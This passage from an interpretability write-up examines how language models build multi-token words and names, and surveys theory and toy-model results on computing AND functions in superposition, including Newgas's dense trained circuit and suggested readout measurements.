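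The difference is also less clear as a share of each model's layers. Pythia 1B, which uses rotary encoding, reaches 80% after four of its 16 layers, and GPT-2 XL, which uses learned positions, reaches it after eight of its 48. The models differ more clearly after layer 1, when Pythia 1B is at 60% and GPT-2 XL is at 2%. Pythia and GPT-J run attention and the MLP in parallel, so the layer 1 MLP doesn't receive the output of attention in the same layer. The two stages must therefore span at least two layers in those models.

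Kamoda and colleagues studied the attention stage in the smallest GPT-2 without running the model on any text. They used the first layer's weights to split each attention score into six terms, which depend on the two tokens, their positions or a mixture of both. When the current token is "iens", head 7's term for the two tokens is highest for "sap" and second highest for "Al", out of all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary. Joined to "iens", these form "sapiens" and "Aliens". Two of the position terms favour nearby tokens. One grows steadily towards the current position, and the other is wave-shaped.

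A head like this can supply part of an AND before the MLP runs. Suppose it puts a weight of 0.8 on "sap" when the current token is "iens" and 0.2 when it is any other token. A neuron that reads only the signal from "sap" then has pre-activations of 0.8 for the pair, 0.2 for "sap" before another token, and 0 in the two cells without "sap". Its excess is already 0.6 before the activation function. The analysis by Kamoda and colleagues covers only attention, so it can't show whether the MLP uses this signal.

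This effect seems small in Llama 2-7B, since patching attention in folder/food pairs changes almost nothing. In GPT-2 Large and XL, the transfer takes several layers, so the first layer of the smallest GPT-2 may show only the start of it.

### Words and names without a single token

Busigin and Pinter could study only words that have their own token. They acknowledge that rare words, technical terms and names may work differently, but these are the cases where combining tokens matters most. When "poor" is split into "po|or", the model already has a vector for the whole word and later layers trained to use it, whereas it has no such vector for "Michael Jordan".

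The two kinds of pair also differ in how often they occur in training. The tokenizer turns "poor" into one token, so "po|or" is rare, whereas "Michael" followed by "Jordan" may occur thousands of times. A dedicated detector for "po|or" would seldom be useful, so models may rebuild such words using more general information about spelling.

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found further support for this in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* by splitting questions into single characters. In Gemma-2-9B, at the layer with the highest recovery, about 96% of the original tokens were still among the closest matches to the model's internal vectors. Blocking attention between characters of the same token in the first five layers reduced this recovery. But recovery doesn't explain why some models lost more accuracy than others. Qwen2.5-7B recovered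 only 51-55% of the tokens and lost 2 to 9 percentage points of accuracy, while Llama-3.2-3B recovered 56-71% and lost 31 to 36 points.

Words that the tokenizer always splits have no single-token version to compare against, so Kaplan and colleagues tested them by inserting the vector from the last token into a prompt to repeat a word. With vectors from layers 5 to 7 of Llama 2-7B, the model wrote out the full word in 64% of cases. For 23% of the words, it failed with vectors from every layer, so the inner lexicon seems to have gaps.

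Mehta, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Defragmenting Language Models*, used a similar test on Qwen3 and found that longer words often form in steps. For "L|ay|la", the model could repeat "Lay" from the vector at "ay" in the first layer, and "Layla" from the vector at "la" in the fifth. A neuron that responds to "Layla" might therefore compute only the second AND, combining "la" with an already assembled "Lay".

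*Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) reports that information about the individual tokens fades from the model's vectors for multi-token words and for names such as "Neil Young". This fits the idea that the model replaces the tokens with a representation of the whole word or name, but the fading doesn't show which neurons built that representation.

The crossed experiment would also work for names, because a neuron's excess can be measured without a single-token version of the name. Only canonicity requires one, and the repetition test could replace canonicity as the measure of whether the model has put the name together.

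## Can many neurons compute an AND that none of them computes alone?

Most of the tests so far score one neuron at a time. But later neurons and attention heads receive readouts, which are weighted sums over many neurons. A readout's excess is the sum of the neurons' excesses with the same weights, so a readout can be an exact AND even if none of the neurons is.

In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) study how far this can go with a task they call Universal-AND. A layer receives m yes-or-no inputs, of which at most s are on at once. For every pair of inputs, some weighted sum of d neurons' outputs must show whether both are on. With 100 inputs there are 4,950 pairs, and the aim is to use far fewer neurons than that.

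The readout must be within a small error ε of the right answer, 0 or 1, on every allowed input. This is stricter than requiring a cut-off that separates the pair from everything else, which a plain sum can provide. If the readout is within ε of the right answer in all four cells, its excess is within 4ε of 1. A plain sum has an excess of zero, so its error is at least 1/4 in some cell.

### Neurons that read random subsets

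In the construction by Hänni and colleagues, each neuron has a weight of 1 on a small random subset of the inputs, 0 on the rest, and a bias of -1. A neuron outputs zero unless at least two inputs in its subset are on. The readout for a pair averages the outputs of all the neurons whose subsets include both inputs.

Suppose the inputs are 100 first names and 100 surnames, and exactly one of each is on at a time. Each of 1,000 neurons reads any given name with probability 0.1, so about ten neurons read both "Michael" and "Jordan".

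| Name | How many of the ten fire, on average | Readout |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | 10 | 1 |
| Michael Duncan | 1 | 0.1 |
| Tim Jordan | 1 | 0.1 |
| Tim Duncan | 0.1 | 0.01 |

The readout's excess is 1 - 0.1 - 0.1 + 0.01 = 0.81. Each of the ten neurons has about the same excess alone, since it computes an AND of a set of first names and a set of surnames. Testing each neuron separately would therefore find this circuit. The readout is more reliable than a single neuron because each neuron also fires for about 100 of the 10,000 names, but different neurons fire for different names.

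With so few neurons, chance still causes mistakes. For about one near miss in 600, at least five of the ten neurons fire. There is also roughly a one in three chance that at least one of the 10,000 pairs has no neuron that reads both names. More neurons make both problems rarer. Hänni and colleagues set the probability of a connection to (log m)²/√d, which gives each pair about (log m)⁴ shared neurons. They prove that, for fixed s and large enough m, the number of neurons needed grows only as a power of log m.

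However, that power is high. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the theory, give the width as (log m)⁸/ε² and note that (log m)⁸ is about 25 billion for a million inputs. With an error ε of 0.1, the formula gives 2.5 trillion neurons, five times the number of pairs. This is not a real estimate, because the formula leaves out constant factors, but it shows how little we can learn from the theorem about networks of practical size.

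The theorem also assumes that each input has its own coordinate. If the inputs are in superposition, as they probably are in a residual stream, the number of neurons needed grows roughly as √m.

### How many neurons are necessary?

*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) gives a lower limit on the number of neurons needed to compute k ANDs. In its version of the task, a network computes an ordered list of k ANDs, and the same architecture must be able to compute any such list with different parameters. Even a fixed set of k ANDs can be ordered in k! ways, so the parameters must hold about k log k bits. A square layer of n neurons has n² weights. If the number of layers and the number of bits per weight are fixed, n must be at least proportional to √(k log k).

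Specifying the order of 10,000 ANDs takes about 118,000 bits. A network with a single square matrix of one-bit weights would need at least 344 neurons to store them. A limit of the same form applies to networks that make mistakes on a fixed share of the inputs, if that share is below half.

Adler and Shavit also describe a network that comes close to the limit when at most two inputs are on. Its number of neurons is proportional to √k log k. It computes most ANDs using what they call output channels. Each AND gets its own random set of neurons, and both of its inputs feed every neuron in the set. Hänni and colleagues instead give each input a random set of neurons, and each AND comes from the neurons that its two inputs share.

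Output channels seem better suited to names, because a language model needs only the combinations that people use. The channels work well as long as each input takes part in at most k^(1/4) ANDs, which is 10 for a list of 10,000. A common first name like "Michael" would exceed this limit. Adler and Shavit handle such inputs with shared codes instead.

The lower limit of √(k log k) neurons is compatible with a construction whose width grows only with a power of log m because, as Shi and colleagues explain, the two results concern different tasks. Computing all pairs is one fixed task, so the parameters don't have to specify which ANDs to compute or in what order. A fair comparison would also have to count the readout weights as well as the neurons. The survey adds that the lower limit applies to an architecture that must handle a whole family of tasks, so the limit isn't a minimum for one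 specialised function, such as recognising the particular names that Pythia knows.

### The circuit that training found

These constructions show which weights would work, but training may find others. In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained a small network on Universal-AND with 100 inputs, 1,000 ReLU neurons and exactly three inputs on at a time. A second set of weights, trained together with the first, read out the AND of every pair. Most pairs have neither input on, so Newgas gave equal weight in the loss to the groups of pairs with neither, one and both inputs on. The training also used weight decay, which penalises large weights.

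The trained neurons do not read small subsets. Every neuron has a substantial weight on every input, and the weights cluster around two values. Typically about three quarters are near 0.1 and the rest near -0.25, in no apparent pattern. For any pair of inputs, which we can again call Michael and Jordan, the neurons fall into four classes:

- Class A has a weight of 0.1 on both inputs (about 56% of neurons).
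- Class B1 has 0.1 on Michael and -0.25 on Jordan (19%).
- Class B2 has -0.25 on Michael and 0.1 on Jordan (19%).
- Class C has -0.25 on both (6%).

A neuron's class depends on the pair. A neuron with 75 positive and 25 negative weights contributes to the readouts of all 4,950 pairs. It belongs to class A for 2,775 of them, to B1 or B2 for 1,875, and to class C for 300.

Newgas explains the circuit with a truth table that uses a bias of 0.05 and leaves out the third active input. In the readout, each letter stands for the average output of its class. The last column adds the non-linear excess.

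| Class | Michael and Jordan | Jordan only | Michael only | Neither | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0 |
| B1 | 0 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.05 | -0.10 |
| B2 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.05 | -0.10 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | +0.05 |
| 4(A + C - B1 - B2) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 |

None of the classes computes an AND. Class A computes a plain sum. B1 responds most strongly to Michael without Jordan, and B2 to Jordan without Michael. Class C has a small positive excess, but it is a NOR, active only when both inputs are off. The readout is still an exact AND, with an excess of 4 × (0 + 0.05 + 0.10 + 0.10) = 1. The negative excesses of B1 and B2 add to the total because the readout subtracts those classes.

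The excess comes entirely from neurons that are silent when Michael and Jordan are both on. Only class A is active on the pair, and it accounts for the readout's entire output of 1, but its own excess is zero. Without class A, the readout would be 0 for the pair, -0.6 for either input alone and -0.2 for neither, so its excess would still be 1. A search for neurons that respond to "Michael Jordan" would therefore find only class A, whose contribution is additive.

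### Why random weights also work

The readout works for a wide range of weights. If Jordan is off, a neuron's weight on Jordan makes no difference. Class A then has the same output as B1, and class C the same as B2, so A + C - B1 - B2 is zero. The same reasoning applies if Michael is off. Only when both inputs are on can the four classes fail to cancel. With b for the bias, u for the positive weight and l for the negative one, the combination then equals

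f(b + 2u) - 2f(b + u + l) + f(b + 2l)

This expression has the same form as the excess, but it compares neurons with different weights instead of inputs with different tokens. The expression can't be negative because ReLU is convex. With the weights in the table, its value is 0.25 - 0 + 0 = 0.25, and multiplying by 4 gives 1.

The weights therefore don't have to be 0.1 and -0.25. Hänni and colleagues prove that a wide enough layer with random normally distributed weights and no bias makes every pairwise AND readable. Their readout adds neurons whose weights on the two inputs have the same sign and subtracts those whose weights have opposite signs, which is the same A + C - B1 - B2 pattern. A similar pattern appeared when Newgas froze the first layer at its random starting weights and trained only the readout. Learning the two-valued weights reduced the loss only by a constant factor.

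Other readouts of the same neurons compute other functions. For example, (20/3)(B1 + B2) - (40/3)C is 1 if exactly one of the inputs is on and 0 otherwise, so it is an XOR, with an excess of -2. It needs larger weights than the AND, so weight decay would make a model less likely to use it.

### The third active input

The truth table leaves out the other 98 inputs, one of which is on whenever Michael and Jordan both are. If we take the weights and the bias of 0.05 literally, a neuron outputs 0.35 when all three active inputs have a weight of 0.1, and zero when any of them has a weight of -0.25.

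Averaging over the remaining active inputs raises the excess from 0 to 0.016 for class A, from -0.10 to -0.049 for B1 and B2, and from 0.05 to 0.148 for class C. Class A is now a very weak AND, since its excess is small compared with its average output of 0.26 on the pair. The readout averages 1.05 for the pair and still exactly 0 in the other three cells.

Individual readouts vary around these averages because each class contains a limited number of neurons. With 1,000 neurons, the standard deviation is about 0.03 for pairs with both inputs on, 0.06 for pairs with one on and 0.12 for pairs with neither on. Each example has 4,656 pairs with neither input on, and the largest error among these would typically be about 0.4. A cut-off of 0.7 would therefore usually separate the three correct pairs from all the others, even though there are only about a fifth as many neurons as pairs. With 100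 neurons, the errors would be about three times as large, and many wrong pairs would exceed the cut-off.

Newgas treats this interference as random noise and estimates that its variance grows with s²/d in the dense circuit and with s/(√d (log m)²) in the sparse construction. By this estimate, the dense circuit is more accurate if s grows more slowly than √d/(log m)². The comparison holds only for very large networks. With 100 inputs and 1,000 neurons, √d/(log m)² is about 1.5 (using natural logarithms), which is less than the three active inputs. At that size, the sparse construction would also connect each neuron to about two thirds of the inputs. The estimate therefore can't explain why this network became dense. Weight decay is a more direct explanation, because it penalizes many small weights less than a few large ones that do the same computation. Even when the network had enough neurons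 for one per pair, it did not learn separate detectors.

The circuit also depends on few inputs being on at once. With about ten or more active inputs, and especially with 100 neurons or fewer, training tended towards simpler solutions. In one, each input that is on adds about 0.4 to the readout, which is therefore 0.8 for the pair and 0.4 for either input alone. A cut-off of 0.6 would identify the pair correctly every time, but the excess is zero because 0.8 is the sum of the two single-input readouts.

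### Measuring readouts as well as neurons

If a model uses a circuit like this, a list of neurons with a large positive excess will miss most of it. Researchers should also measure the excess of weighted sums of neurons and keep the negative terms.

Google DeepMind's athlete experiment partly did this, but it left out neurons whose excess did not increase. In the truth table, this filter would keep only class C and attribute 4 × 0.05 = 0.2 of the readout's excess of 1, or 20%, to new ANDs. With the third active input included, the share would be about 63%. The true share is 100% in both cases, because the layer's input is additive. The median of 23% in Pythia could therefore understate how much of the lookup those layers computed themselves.

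It would be better to measure the excess at the output of MLP 2, the first layer of the extracted model. Apart from the effect of normalisation, any excess there must be new, so no filter is needed. The swap test measured only the overall size of these pair terms. Measuring the excess along the input weights of each neuron in the next layers would show whether those neurons receive an AND for a particular name.

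These directions come from the model, which matters because researchers who instead train a new readout for each name will probably find an AND whether or not the model uses one. An MLP layer in Pythia 2.8B has about as many neurons as the crossed table has names, so each readout has enough free weights to single out almost any name. More names would reduce this problem but not remove it, because ANDs are readable even from layers with random weights. Hänni and colleagues urge caution about probes for this reason. A layer with random weights is a useful comparison, and changing the activity along the readout direction would test whether later layers respond to it.

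### From toy models to language models

The network in Newgas had an unusually large readout, with 10 million weights compared with 100,000 in the first layer. It also had to compute the AND of every pair, whereas a language model can ignore combinations of names that nobody has. *Progress report on a Toy Model Of Memorization* is closer to the athlete problem in this respect.

In *Progress report on a Toy Model Of Memorization* (2025), a network adds the embeddings of two tokens and has to return the bit randomly assigned to that combination. In a small example with three possible tokens in each position, one neuron fires if both tokens are number 1 or 3. Another fires if the first token is number 1 or 2 and the second is number 2. Their sum reproduces a table of nine bits, although each neuron alone gets some entries wrong. Trained networks spread the table over all their neurons and stored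 about 2 bits per parameter. The best construction in the post reached only 1.58, so part of what the trained networks do remains unexplained.

Training can also produce sparse circuits, or networks that don't share neurons between computations at all. An earlier toy network appeared to compute the ReLU of each of 100 inputs with 50 neurons. Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026) found in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* that its training targets also contained an unintended weighted sum of other inputs. Without that sum in the targets, the network did no better on sparse inputs than one that computes 50 of the ReLUs perfectly and ignores the rest.

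In *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) then trained a network on the corrected task with the fourth power of the error as the loss, which penalises large errors more heavily than the square does. This network computed all 100 functions about equally well. It used five to seven neurons for each function, and each neuron served 10 to 12 functions. When they moved one function's activations onto another function's neurons, the strongest output switched to the second function in every case they tested. The result shows that the choice of loss can determine whether neurons are shared, but it doesn't show how a network would learn ANDs, because the task has no pairs.

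Shi and colleagues conclude that the theory does not yet explain when training finds such circuits. Language models also differ from the toy network in ways that could matter. The inputs in Newgas are almost independent, so interference behaves like noise and averages out over many neurons. In text, "Tim" and "Duncan" occur together far more often than chance would predict, and the same interference can recur each time they do. A token pair activates only two inputs, one for each token, but the residual stream also carries features of the rest of the text. If ten or more of those features reach the same neurons at once, the toy results suggest that training may no longer produce the dense circuit.
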